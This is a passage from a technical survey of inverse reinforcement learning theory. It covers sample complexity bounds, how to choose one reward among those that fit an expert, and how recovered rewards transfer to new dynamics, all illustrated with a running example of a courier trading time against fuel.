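is enough, up to logarithmic factors. Here K is the number of functions V needed to approximate all those of interest, and log K is at most of order S. With yes or no answers, the factor 1/π_min disappears. If the evaluation policy is the expert's own and rewards are at most 1 in size, T⁴ improves to T³, and the learner doesn't need a lower limit on the expert's action probabilities. When a deterministic expert also collected the data, C* is at most 1. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of order T²SC* min(S,A)/ε², so the dependence on coverage is real, but the powers of T don't match, and those of S match only if there are at least as many actions as states.

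In the courier example, poor coverage can have the same effect as a small eigenvalue. Suppose a dispatcher first decides which kind of choice the courier will face, so that T = 2 and S = 3. In the data, the dispatcher picks conflicts with probability (1−ρ)/2. If the evaluation policy does the same, C* is 2/3 at every ρ. If it picks conflicts half the time, C* is (2/3)/(1−ρ²), which is 0.67 at ρ = 0 and 33.5 at ρ = 0.99. This expression is one third of the trace of M⁻¹, so it grows as 1/λ_min(M), although C* is defined without features.

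Zhao and colleagues' algorithm also subtracts a penalty from each reward, with larger penalties where the data are sparse. With high probability, the estimated reward then never exceeds the true one, so planning with it does not favor poorly known actions because of overestimated rewards. If the reward error is at most ε along some optimal policy, the best policy for the estimated reward loses at most ε under the true reward.

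If the learner can choose its own actions while collecting data, A replaces C* in the bound, and the learner needs on the order of T⁴SA log K/ε² trajectories. However, the theorem assumes that ε is at most T⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. For T = 10, S = 10 and A = 4, this is about 2×10⁻¹⁹, which means more than 10⁴² trajectories. The result therefore shows how the requirement grows as ε approaches zero, but does not cover ordinary accuracies.

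### Large state spaces and a softer test

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they give no guarantee when the state space is continuous. In a linear MDP, where the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features, many reinforcement-learning guarantees depend on d alone. But Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* that estimating the feasible set in a linear MDP still requires a number of expert samples that grows in proportion to S, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it anywhere.

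The earlier example with one feature and two states becomes harder with more states. Suppose there are S equally likely states, and in each one action A has feature value ½ and action B has −½. Every non-negative weight fits an expert who takes A everywhere, but only a weight of zero fits one who takes B in a single state. A learner who has queried fewer than half of the states has probably missed the exception, and its estimated set is then badly wrong. If the learner knows the expert's policy in advance, it doesn't have to search for the exception, and on the order of T⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration trajectories are enough.

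The exception hardly matters for behaviour, though. With a weight of 1, the expert's single odd choice costs it 1/S on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the strict test with a score, the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under the reward in question:

J*(r) − J(π_E; r).

Here J*(r) is the best possible value under r, and J(π_E; r) is the expert's. Feasible rewards score zero, and rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal score close to zero. In their example, an expert always picks a muffin, worth 1 to her, over a cake worth 0.99 and a soup worth −1. A reward that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake is infeasible but scores only 0.01, while one that values the soup at 1 and the other two at −1 scores 2.

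Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment. For any reward that a user then proposes, it estimates the two values and accepts the reward if their difference is below a threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimated scores are within ε of the true ones, given, up to logarithmic factors,

- T³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories, and
- T⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration trajectories in a linear MDP.

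Neither number depends on S or on an eigenvalue. As in Abbeel and Ng's bound, the demonstrations only have to determine the expert's feature expectation. With finitely many states and unrestricted rewards, exploration requires on the order of T³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² trajectories, which Lazzati and colleagues prove is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

However, the score can't distinguish rewards that differ only in rare situations. For the courier who always takes route A, the backwards weights (0.2, 0.8) score 0.3 at ρ = 0 but 0.003 at ρ = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.01, the learner accepts them at ρ = 0.99, along with (0, 1), which gives time no value. Rejecting them would require an accuracy a hundred times finer than at ρ = 0 and, by these formulas, 10,000 times as many trajectories. The score also doesn't measure how a reward ranks the actions that the expert never takes. A reward that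 values the muffin at 0.99, the soup at 1 and the cake at −1 also scores 0.01.

### From reward errors to weight errors

Write Φ for the table of feature values, with one row for each state and action and one column for each feature. Suppose two linear rewards differ by at most ε everywhere, and let u be the difference between their weights. Every entry of Φu is then at most ε in size, and there are SA entries, so

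σ_min(Φ) · ‖u‖ ≤ ‖Φu‖ ≤ √(SA) · ε.

The first inequality holds because Φ stretches every vector by at least a factor of σ_min(Φ), its smallest singular value. The weights can therefore differ by at most √(SA)·ε/σ_min(Φ).

For the courier, σ_min(Φ) = 1 and SA = 4, so the limit is 2ε, which some pairs of weights reach. This limit doesn't depend on ρ because the table lists each kind of choice once, however rare it is. The table is badly conditioned if the conflicts are small. If they have x = (h, −h) instead of (1, −1), then σ_min(Φ) = h for h below 1, and rewards within ε of each other determine θ₁ + θ₂ to within 2ε but θ₁ − θ₂ only to within 2ε/h. With h = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the sum can be off by 0.002 and the difference by 0.2, so an accurate reward estimate can still leave the difference between the weights poorly determined.

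Many guarantees limit the average error instead of the largest one, so how rare the conflicts are also matters. The next table shows, again for full-size conflicts, the largest error in θ₁ − θ₂ that each kind of guarantee allows for the courier.

| Quantity that is at most ε | Formula | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reward error in any state and action | 2ε | 2ε | 2ε |
| Root-mean-square reward error in the data | ε·√(8/(1−ρ)) | 2.8ε | 28ε |
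| Average absolute reward error in the data | 4ε/(1−ρ) | 4ε | 400ε |

The first row is the strongest guarantee, but it requires accurate information about conflicts, however rare they are.

Even if the true reward is linear, the nearest member of the estimated set may not be. Fitting weights to that member by least squares solves this problem without changing the bound on the weight error. Discarding the non-linear members of the estimated set does not work. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, or to stay the same at every step, amounts to choosing a set of features, and Metelli and colleagues show that both restrictions destroy the continuity on which their rate depends. For example, with rewards that can't change over time, they construct a two-step problem in which an arbitrarily small error in one transition probability moves the set by at least ¼. Requiring a minimum margin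 can even leave the estimated set empty. Their minimax rate therefore doesn't carry over to linear rewards in general.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Choosing a single reward from the set of rewards that fit the expert requires an additional rule. For an entropy-regularised expert, this set consists of the rewards β log π(a|s) plus a shaping term, so a learner can first estimate the policy and then choose the shaping term.

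Among the rewards that fit the expert, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* picks the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits. In a one-step problem, this subtracts the expert's average reward in each state. For a courier with weights (0.8, 0.2) and β = 1, the estimated rewards for the two routes in a conflict are 0.21 and −0.39, while the true rewards are 0.3 and −0.3. Both pairs differ by 0.6, and this difference determines the courier's choice.

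Suppose the policy class contains the expert's policy and has about D parameters, and every policy in it takes each action with probability at least α. If the learner knows the transitions and how often the expert visits each state, the mean squared error of the reward is at most of order

β² · (log(1/α) + 2)² · Dτ/N,

up to further logarithmic factors. N counts consecutive decisions in one long trajectory, and τ is the number of steps it takes the process to forget where it started. The bound has no eigenvalue because choosing the smallest reward is an orthogonal projection, which can't magnify an error in β log π. For the courier, the mean squared error equals β·uᵀHu, where u is the error in the corresponding weights, so it is as insensitive to rare conflicts as the Hessian norm. Recovering the weights again means dividing by λ_min(H).

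Without a parametric class, smoothness limits the rate. If the expert's action values have k derivatives in an m-dimensional state space, the mean squared error falls as N^(−2k/(2k+m)), up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound matches this exponent. With k = 2 and m = 4, halving the root-mean-square error takes 16 times as much data.

In practice the learner knows neither the transitions nor the expert's visiting frequencies. The computable version approximates the value function by a weighted sum of basis functions, and its error bound contains the factor

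1 / ( (1−γ)⁴ · λ_min(G₁)⁴ · λ_min(G₂)⁴ ).

G₁ is the second-moment matrix of the basis functions, and G₂ is the corresponding matrix with a separate copy of each function for every action. Near-dependence among the basis functions shrinks the smallest eigenvalue of each matrix. If both eigenvalues fall to a tenth of their original values, the bound rises by a factor of 10⁸. The learner chooses these functions, which are not the reward's features. Much of this factor reflects the choice of coordinates, because replacing the functions with uncorrelated combinations that have the same span leaves the exact solution of the equations unchanged.

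GenPQR, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), asks the user to supply the missing information. The user states what the average reward in each state would be under some reference policy ν. In the simplest case, ν always takes one anchor action whose reward is known, such as doing nothing at a reward of zero. Write g(s) for the stated average. With rewards measured in units of β, the method has three steps:

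1. Estimate log π(a|s) with any classifier that outputs probabilities.
2. Treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward and estimate Q(s,a), the expected discounted sum from taking action a and following ν afterwards.
3. Return Q(s,a) minus its average under ν in that state, plus g(s).

Exactly one reward satisfies both the data and the user's condition, and with unlimited data these steps find it. With N observed transitions, the root-mean-square error is at most of order

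( √(C₁C₂) / (1−γ) ) · ( e + √(d_Q/N) + √(d_π/(N·p)) ),

up to logarithmic factors. C₁ is the largest ratio of ν's action probabilities to the expert's, and C₂ is a broader measure of how well the data cover the states and actions that ν would reach. The terms d_Q and d_π measure the complexity of the function classes for Q and the policy, e is the error from a class too small to represent Q, and p is the smallest action probability.

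A poor choice of anchor makes C₁ large. For a courier with weights (8, 2) and β = 1, route B has a probability of 1 in 22,000 when the features agree, so C₁ is 22,000 if route B is the anchor and close to 1 if route A is. The factor 1/p is 22,000 with either anchor, but it seems to come from the proof. It appears when the proof converts a KL divergence into a squared error in log π, and the least-squares analysis makes the same conversion with a factor of only about log(1/α). Reducing the smallest probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies 1/p by a thousand, but raises the least-squares bound on the squared error only about tenfold.

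The anchor also mattered in the experiments. With 200 trajectories and a rare anchor action, GenPQR had a mean squared reward error of 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns one of its components only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action. With 2500 trajectories and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The anchor's true reward was zero in these simulations, so they don't test what happens when the user's condition is wrong. A wrong condition doesn't change how policies compare in the same environment, but it may change how they compare under other dynamics.

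Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average over the rewards that fit the expert, without adding any such condition. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average, the centroid. Planning with the centroid therefore minimises the average loss. They derive a closed form for the centroid under three models of the expert and give an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone.

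The set of rewards that fit the expert is unbounded, so an average over it exists only if the set is restricted, and the choice of restriction affects the average. Lazzati and Metelli show that allowing every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some expert policies, because more of the permitted rewards make those policies optimal. They choose a bounded region that avoids this. For the two models in which the expert acts randomly, they also assume that every action has positive probability. With an entropy-regularised expert, every reward in the set contains the term β log π(a|s), so the estimate becomes unstable as an action's probability approaches zero.

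For the courier who always takes route A, all the rewards between −1 and 1 that fit average to 1/3 for route A and −1/3 for route B in both kinds of choice. These averages correspond to the weights (2/3, 0), which give fuel no weight, as Komanduru and Honorio's program also does.

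## Using the recovered reward under other dynamics

The transfer error of a recovered reward is the value, measured by the true reward, that the learner loses by acting on the inferred reward in a new environment. This error can be large even if the learner imitates the expert almost perfectly in the original environment, because a direction in weight space that hardly mattered during the demonstrations may determine every choice in the new one.

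### The courier in a second city

Suppose a learner watches an entropy-regularised courier with β = 1 make N choices in a city where the features have correlation ρ. The learner then has to work in a second city, where every choice has x = (1,−1), so that time and fuel always conflict. Its expected loss per choice there, entropy included, is about

1/(N(1−ρ)).

To see why, let p be the probability that the courier takes route A in a conflict. A weight error u causes a loss of about ½·p(1−p)·(u₁−u₂)² per choice in the second city. Information about θ₁−θ₂ comes from the roughly N(1−ρ)/2 conflicts in the first city, each contributing p(1−p). The average of (u₁−u₂)² is therefore the reciprocal of p(1−p)·N(1−ρ)/2. The factors p(1−p) cancel, so the loss is the same whatever the courier's weights.

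With N = 1000 and ρ = 0.99, the loss is 0.1, a hundred times the 0.001 that the same learner loses in the first city. The 0.1 is rough because it relies on a quadratic approximation and the data contain only about 5 conflicts. For a courier with weights (0, 0) and a maximum-likelihood learner with no limit on its weights, the exact expected loss is about 0.16. Two thirds of that comes from samples in which the courier took the same route in every conflict. The learner then always takes that route in the second city and loses log 2, or 0.69, per choice.

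More data from the first city would help, but slowly. A few choices from the second city help much more, because each one is a conflict and is worth 200 choices from the first. The table shows the results of dividing 1000 observations between the two cities for a courier with weights (0, 0). The second column gives the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian summed over all the observed choices.

| Choices observed (first city, second city) | Smallest eigenvalue | Expected loss in first city | Expected loss in second city |
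|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 0 | 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 990, 10 | 7.5 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |
| 500, 500 | 249 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0, 1000 | 0 | does not fall with N | 0.0005 |

The top and bottom rows show two different problems. In the first city, the difference θ₁−θ₂ is a weak direction, so its error shrinks as N grows, but a hundred times more slowly than at ρ = 0. In the second city, no choice depends on the sum θ₁+θ₂, so no amount of data from that city can determine it. Observing the courier in both cities solves both problems.

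### Shaping terms in a new environment

The two cities differ only in which choices come up. In problems with more than one step, the transitions can change too, and then the shaping terms that were harmless during the demonstrations may cause errors. If the transition probabilities change from P to P′, the old shaping term v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) equals a harmless shaping term for P′ plus

γ Σₛ′ [P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] v(s′).

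This remainder depends on the action, so it can make the wrong action look better. (The problem arises because the reward depends only on the state and action, so it has the old transition probabilities built into it. A shaping term that also depends on the next state stays harmless under any transitions.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023 that a reward generalises to new transition laws only if the learner identifies it up to a constant. The learner can do this from two experts in different environments if the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues holds, but that result assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the rank condition holds and transfer still fails.

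The example has two states (0 and 1), two actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, whatever the action. In one training environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except for action 0 in state 0, where it is 0.25 + η. The rank condition holds for any positive η.

Suppose the learner infers the true reward with its sign reversed. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the future, so the expert acts at random under either reward. In the second, the expert's behaviour differs between the two rewards only because of η. With η = 0.01, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 with probability 49.8 per cent under the true reward and 50.2 per cent under the reversed one. The learner would need to observe about 12,000 decisions in state 0 before the standard error of its estimated probability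 was as small as this difference.

The test environment gives the agent real control. In state 0, action 0 stays there and action 1 leads to state 1, which the agent can never leave. The expert takes action 1 with probability 79 per cent, but a learner with the reversed reward does so with probability 4 per cent. Starting in either state with equal probability, it loses 4.81 in discounted value out of about 16.2. (The paper's formula for this environment has state 1 where its numbers require state 0. The environment as printed would give a loss of about 1.1.)

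### Principal angles

Principal angles measure how close two subspaces come to sharing a direction, which a rank condition can't do. For two subspaces of equal dimension, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. Repeating the search among vectors orthogonal to those already picked gives the remaining angles, one per dimension. In practice, the learner can compute an orthonormal basis for each subspace and multiply the transpose of one basis matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles.

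Here each of the two subspaces contains the shaping terms for one transition law and has dimension S. Both contain the constant rewards, so the first angle is always zero. The second angle, ω₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds. In the example, ω₂ is 36° at η = 0.75, 3.8° at η = 0.1 and 0.37° at η = 0.01.

Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the transfer error is then at most

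ε = ε̂ / (c₁c₂ · sin²(ω₂/2))

under every possible transition law. The proof has three steps:

1. If an expert is nearly optimal under the recovered reward, that reward differs from the true one by a shaping term for the expert's environment plus an error of length at most √(2ε̂/c₂). The true reward therefore lies in a narrow band around the recovered one, running along the shaping directions.
2. The second expert gives another band. The two bands cross at an angle of at least ω₂, apart from the constant direction that they share, and the farthest point in their intersection is √(2ε̂/c₂)/sin(ω₂/2) from the centre.
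3. In any environment, a reward error of length ℓ costs at most ℓ²/(2c₁) in value.

The angle ω₂ plays the role of a smallest eigenvalue. If we add the two matrices that project onto the directions each expert determines, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum, excluding constant rewards, is 1 − cos ω₂, or 2·sin²(ω₂/2). The equations of Ramponi and colleagues give the same expression for two columns of a Jacobian at angle ω₂.

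For an entropy-regularised expert, the other constants are

c₁ = βν(1−γ)² and c₂ = ν · exp(−2R/(β(1−γ))) / (2DS · A^(2+1/(1−γ))).

R is the largest absolute reward, D is the greatest distance between two permitted rewards, and ν is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. The formula for c₂ assumes that β is less than D. In the two-state example with rewards between −1 and 1, 1/(c₁c₂) is about 10¹⁸, so the bound is not useful for any realistic data set. The factor for the angle, 1/sin²(ω₂/2), is only 11 at η = 0.75 but about 98,000 at η = 0.01. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open when they can be improved. Using the Tsallis entropy as the regulariser instead removes the exponential dependence on the horizon, but 1/(c₁c₂) is still about 10¹² in this example.

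Their algorithm finds a suitable reward from 128K·log(6SA/δ)/ε̂² demonstrations by each of K experts, if the absolute values of the rewards sum to at most 1. Since ε̂ must shrink with sin²(ω₂/2), halving a small angle multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 16. If the error fell as 1/N, as in their 2026 theorem, the factor would be 4.

The angle also does not capture the courier's problem, because shaping subspaces depend on the transitions and not on how often each state occurs. The rarity of a conflict therefore leaves every angle unchanged and affects the bound only through ν.

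With a single expert, the bound on the transfer error from transition law P₀ to P is

(2/c₁) · max( 2ε̂/c₂, D² sin² ω_max ),

where ω_max is the largest principal angle between the two shaping subspaces. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the term with the angle. This result therefore covers only environments similar to the expert's. The sine of ω_max is at most γ/(1−γ)·√(S/A) times the spectral norm of P − P₀, so a small change in the transitions guarantees a small angle. The converse is false. In the two-state example at η = 0, the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, yet the shaping subspaces are identical.

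Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-expert result on a 6-by-6 grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent one step too far. One expert worked in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and the probability of a push ranged from 0.01 to 1. Stronger wind made the second angle larger, and the recovered rewards transferred better both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction from before. The improvement was greater in the windless grid. But the data sets contained between 1000 and a million trajectories of 100 steps, far more than a human expert could supply. The reward had a separate weight for each of the 144 state-action pairs, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that a smaller reward class would require less data.

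### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, a learner that chooses its environments well can need fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that picks from a fixed menu of environments, which share the expert's reward but differ in their transitions or starting states. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one environment and receives m trajectories from an entropy-regularised expert, for a total of N = nm. It aims to minimise the largest transfer error over the menu. This approach makes sense when the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is scarce, as when a robotics lab changes the friction or mass of an object that a skilled operator handles.

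Write H_P for the Hessian in environment P at the true weights. It is zero along the directions that P leaves undetermined. Let U be the identifiable subspace, which contains every direction that the menu as a whole can reveal, and let d_U be its dimension. After k rounds the learner has accumulated the information matrix

H_k = H_P₁ + … + H_P_k,

where P₁ to P_k are the environments it picked. The smallest eigenvalue of H_k on U, written λ_k, measures the information about the worst-determined direction that the menu can reveal. It stays at zero until the chosen environments cover all of U.

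The learner fits the weights by minimising the sum of the min-max losses from all rounds. First, it removes the part of each feature average that lies in directions where the environment can't determine the weights. With random transitions, that part adds only noise to the weight estimate and could pull it away from what the learner inferred from other environments. The learner can find these directions before seeing any demonstrations, because they are the same for all weights.

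Let u be the error in the estimated weights. Once λ_k is large enough, then with probability at least 1−δ

uᵀH_k u ≤ E², where E² is about (40d★/m) · log(3d★nm/(βδ)).

Here the total number of rounds n replaces k in the logarithm, which makes the bound slightly looser. The effective dimension d★ is at least βd_U. The true weights therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate that is longer in directions where the learner has less information. The ellipsoid shrinks because H_k grows, while E² hardly changes from round to round.

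The ellipsoid describes errors in the environments observed so far, but the transfer error in P depends on H_P. Villin and colleagues connect the two through the information gain g_k(P), the largest value that

uᵀH_P u / uᵀH_k u

takes over all directions u in U. The transfer error in P is then at most g_k(P)·E². A large gain means that P depends on a direction about which the learner knows little. Environments with a large gain are therefore both the hardest to transfer to and the most useful to observe, and the learner picks the one with the largest estimated gain.

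After 1000 choices in the courier's first city, the gain is 0.001 for that city and 0.2 for the second, so the learner moves to the second. By this rule, it would stay there for about 1000 choices, until the two gains were equal.

### The warm-up

The gains depend on the true weights, so the learner needs a reasonable estimate before it can rely on them. The theory therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the learner cycles through the menu. The warm-up ends when

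λ_k ≥ 2R²E², with R = B_φT(T+1)/β,

where B_φ limits the length of the features at each step. This condition serves the same purpose as the burn-in in the single-environment theorem. If λ_sweep is the smallest eigenvalue on U after one pass through K environments, the warm-up takes at most about K·2R²E²/λ_sweep rounds.

For a courier with weights (0, 0), β = 1, m = 1 and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 2.5 million choices if the learner stays in the first city, but about 19,000 if it alternates between the two. Choosing better environments can therefore shorten the burn-in as well as reduce the final error.

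The condition is much too strict for longer tasks. A single trajectory can add at most T²B_φ²/β to any eigenvalue, so with m = 1 the warm-up takes more than 80(T+1)²d_U rounds. At T = 100 this is over 800,000 rounds for each dimension of U. The experiments used trajectories of this length but ran for only 100 rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Rates inside and outside the menu

If the learner picks by estimated gain after the warm-up, the gain of every environment on the menu falls roughly as d_U/(k − k₀), where k₀ is the length of the warm-up. With at most d★T²/β trajectories per round and a warm-up that takes no more than half the rounds, the transfer error in every environment on the menu is at most of order

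d★d_U/(nm),

up to logarithmic factors. It falls as 1/n for fixed m, and the number of environments affects only the warm-up.

The proof tracks the determinant of H_k on U. Observing an environment with gain g multiplies this determinant by at least 1 + g. The eigenvalues of H_k grow at most linearly in k, so the logarithm of the determinant can increase by only about d_U·log k in total. The learner can therefore pick a large-gain environment only a limited number of times. The gains also never rise as data accumulate, so if the largest gain is small on average, it is small at the end.

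For a learner that cycles through all K environments, the same analysis gives an error of order d★K/(nm). Choosing by gain has the better guarantee only if K exceeds d_U, so it gives no advantage with two cities and two weights. But suppose the menu lists 99 copies of the first city and one of the second. After 1000 choices, a cycling learner has seen only 10 in the second city, where its expected loss is 0.03. Dividing the choices evenly between the two kinds of city reduces that loss to 0.001.

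For an environment outside the menu, a second term appears:

d★d_U/(nm) + g_⊥(P)·B_θ²,

up to constants and logarithms. B_θ limits the length of the weights, and g_⊥(P) is the largest eigenvalue of H_P restricted to directions outside U. It is the part of P's behaviour that depends on weights no environment on the menu can reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce it, but adding a suitable environment to the menu does. It is at most the largest eigenvalue of H_P times sin²α, where α is the largest principal angle between U and the directions that P determines, provided P determines no more dimensions than U has. This matches the role of ω_max in the 2024 result for a single expert.

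The summary form of this theorem omits a factor that matters when features are nearly dependent. In the full statement, the term that falls with N also contains a ratio of curvatures. For a given direction in U, this is the curvature in P divided by the greatest curvature in that direction among the environments on the menu, and the theorem uses the largest such ratio over all directions in U. If the menu contains only the courier's first city and P is the second, the ratio is 2/(1−ρ), which is 200 at ρ = 0.99 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 1, the difference θ₁−θ₂ is no longer in U, and its error moves to the term that doesn't fall with N. Zhao and colleagues' coverage coefficient grows for the same reason.

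### Random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues ran their experiments with β = 0.05, one trajectory per round and a separate weight for each state-action pair, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They tested their method with a warm-up lasting a third of the rounds and with no warm-up. In one set of experiments, each menu held ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well. The next table shows the worst transfer error over 1000 new environments, after 100 trajectories from two more varied kinds of menu.

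| Method | Uniformly diverse menu | Arbitrarily diverse menu |
|---|---|---|
| Choice by gain, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Choice by gain after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Environment design | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling through the menu | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

Environment design, an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, looks for environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. Choosing by gain helped most when some environments on the menu were much more informative than others. On the uniformly diverse menus, it picked each environment about equally often and did only slightly better than cycling through them.

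IRL in one environment did worse than behavioural cloning on both kinds of menu. Recovering a reward therefore does not always transfer behaviour better than copying actions does, even though transfer is a common reason for using IRL.

The angles didn't predict transfer well here. Villin and colleagues searched for uniformly diverse menus with second angles near 0.79 radians, but report an average of only 0.03. The arbitrarily diverse menus averaged 0.57, yet rewards learned from them transferred less well than those learned from the uniformly diverse menus, possibly because an angle measures which directions an environment determines but not how precisely it determines them.

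The largest reduction in trajectories came in mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, where the expert earned rewards by waiting at any of three goals. The menu held 100 mazes, about a third of them with every goal walled off. Without a warm-up, the learner needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case error that cycling reached with 100. This fivefold reduction applies only to mazes on the menu. The learner often picked mazes with no reachable goal. When such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which reveals that all the cells it can reach are equally rewarding.

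The warm-up that the theory requires made results worse in practice. On the arbitrarily diverse menus, the worst-case error rose steadily with the share of rounds spent on the warm-up. A share of one third raised the error by about 15 per cent, and cycling throughout roughly tripled it. The fivefold saving therefore comes from a version of the algorithm that the theorems don't cover. Villin and colleagues suggest that choosing by gain may work from the start because it picks environments that reveal directions not yet covered.

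They also tested a version that picks all the environments in advance, using the Hessians at weights of zero. It was competitive on the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling. An expert with weights of zero moves at random, so these Hessians can be a poor guide to what a purposeful expert would reveal.

### What the learner must know in advance

The method assumes that the learner knows the expert's temperature. If the true temperature is β_E and the learner assumes β, it recovers the weights multiplied by β/β_E. For a small mismatch, this adds a loss of at most order

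(β/β_E − 1)² · θᵀH_P θ,

taking the largest value over the menu, and more data don't remove it. For a courier with weights (0.8, 0.2) in the second city, a 10 per cent mismatch adds at most about 0.0008 per choice. The added loss is small because a learner that plans with its assumed temperature still reproduces the expert's behaviour. A perfectly optimal expert is outside the theory. One can approximate such an expert with a very low temperature, but then R and the warm-up grow without limit.

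The learner also has to know the features and the dynamics of every candidate environment. If the courier also cares about noise and the learner has no feature for it, observing the courier in more cities can't reveal the weight on noise. The experiments avoided this problem by giving every state-action pair its own feature, which is possible only in small environments. Villin and colleagues propose learning the features with a neural network but leave this to future work.

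Finally, the learner must choose from a fixed menu of cities. If time and fuel never conflict in any of them, the learner cannot find out how the courier would trade one against the other under any selection rule. The learner can at least detect this gap before asking for any demonstrations.

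## Rescaling, dropping or penalising features

A learner that can't observe the expert in a better-chosen environment can still rescale the features, penalise large weights, merge two similar features, or assume that most weights are zero. Rescaling adds no information. The other methods replace missing data with an assumption about the weights, so they help only as far as the assumption is true.

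### Changing the units

Suppose the learner replaces the features φ with Dφ, where D is an invertible matrix. To describe the same rewards, the weights θ must become (Dᵀ)⁻¹θ, and the Hessian H becomes DHDᵀ. For a weight error u, these changes cancel in the Hessian norm:

(uᵀD⁻¹)(DHDᵀ)((Dᵀ)⁻¹u) = uᵀHu.

The effective dimension tr(Σ_E H⁻¹) is unchanged for the same reason, so the leading term of the bound by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour doesn't depend on units, but the smallest eigenvalue does. The table shows what happens when the learner records the courier's fuel in other units, for weights (0, 0), β = 1, ρ = 0.99 and 1000 choices.

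| Fuel figures | λ_min(H) | Condition number of H | Squared weight error | Squared error in the Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0025 | 199 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Ten times as large | 0.0049 | 5,100 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| A tenth as large | 0.00005 | 5,100 | 20 | 0.002 |

The predicted behaviour is the same in every row. In the second row, the smallest eigenvalue improves while the condition number gets 26 times worse.

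Whitening changes the features' units and axes so that H becomes the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. For the courier, the new features are the rescaled sum and difference of time and fuel, and each new weight has a standard error of 0.03. But the new weight on the difference is only 0.035 times θ₁ − θ₂, so the standard error of θ₁ − θ₂ is still 0.9.

Whitening can shorten the burn-in, which for a fixed effective dimension grows as B_A²/λ, where B_A bounds the length of the summed feature advantages. The original courier rarely faces a conflict. Suppose a second courier faces one in half of all choices, but only a small one, with x = (0.1, −0.1). Both have λ = 0.0025 and a burn-in of about 118,000 choices. Whitening reduces the burn-in to about 1,200 for the small conflicts but leaves it unchanged for the rare ones, because it stretches each rare conflict into a very large feature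 advantage. The learner's estimates are the same before and after whitening, so the long burn-in for small conflicts comes from the coordinates used in the proof, while the one for rare conflicts reflects how few of them the data contain.

The original weights matter for interpretation, such as working out how much extra fuel the courier would burn to save a minute. Any coordinates will do for predicting choices in the same district. Using the reward elsewhere requires accurate values of θ·x for the choices that occur there, and whitening doesn't improve those either.

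### The L2 penalty

An L2 penalty adds (κ/2)‖θ‖² to the negative log-likelihood of the N choices. Take a direction in which H has eigenvalue λ and the true weight is w, with β = 1. Near the true weights, the negative log-likelihood is roughly a parabola with curvature Nλ, and the noise in its slope has variance Nλ. The penalised estimate is therefore about

(Nλ·w + noise) / (Nλ + κ).

On average it keeps the fraction Nλ/(Nλ+κ) of the true weight. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives a mean squared error of

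(Nλ + κ²w²) / (Nλ + κ)².

For the courier at ρ = 0.99 with 1000 choices, Nλ = 2.5 along the difference between the weights. Without a penalty, the error is 0.4. With κ = 2.5, it is 0.1 + 0.25w², so the penalty helps only if |w| is below about 1.1, which means |θ₁ − θ₂| is below about 1.5. For a courier with weights (0.8, 0.2), w = 0.42 and the penalty reduces the error to 0.145, but the learner infers an average difference of 0.3 when the true difference is 0.6. Along the sum of the weights, where Nλ is about 500, the same penalty has almost no effect.

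Any κ below 2/w² reduces the error, and κ = 1/w² reduces it the most. But the learner is trying to estimate w, so choosing κ well requires some idea of how strong the courier's preference could be.

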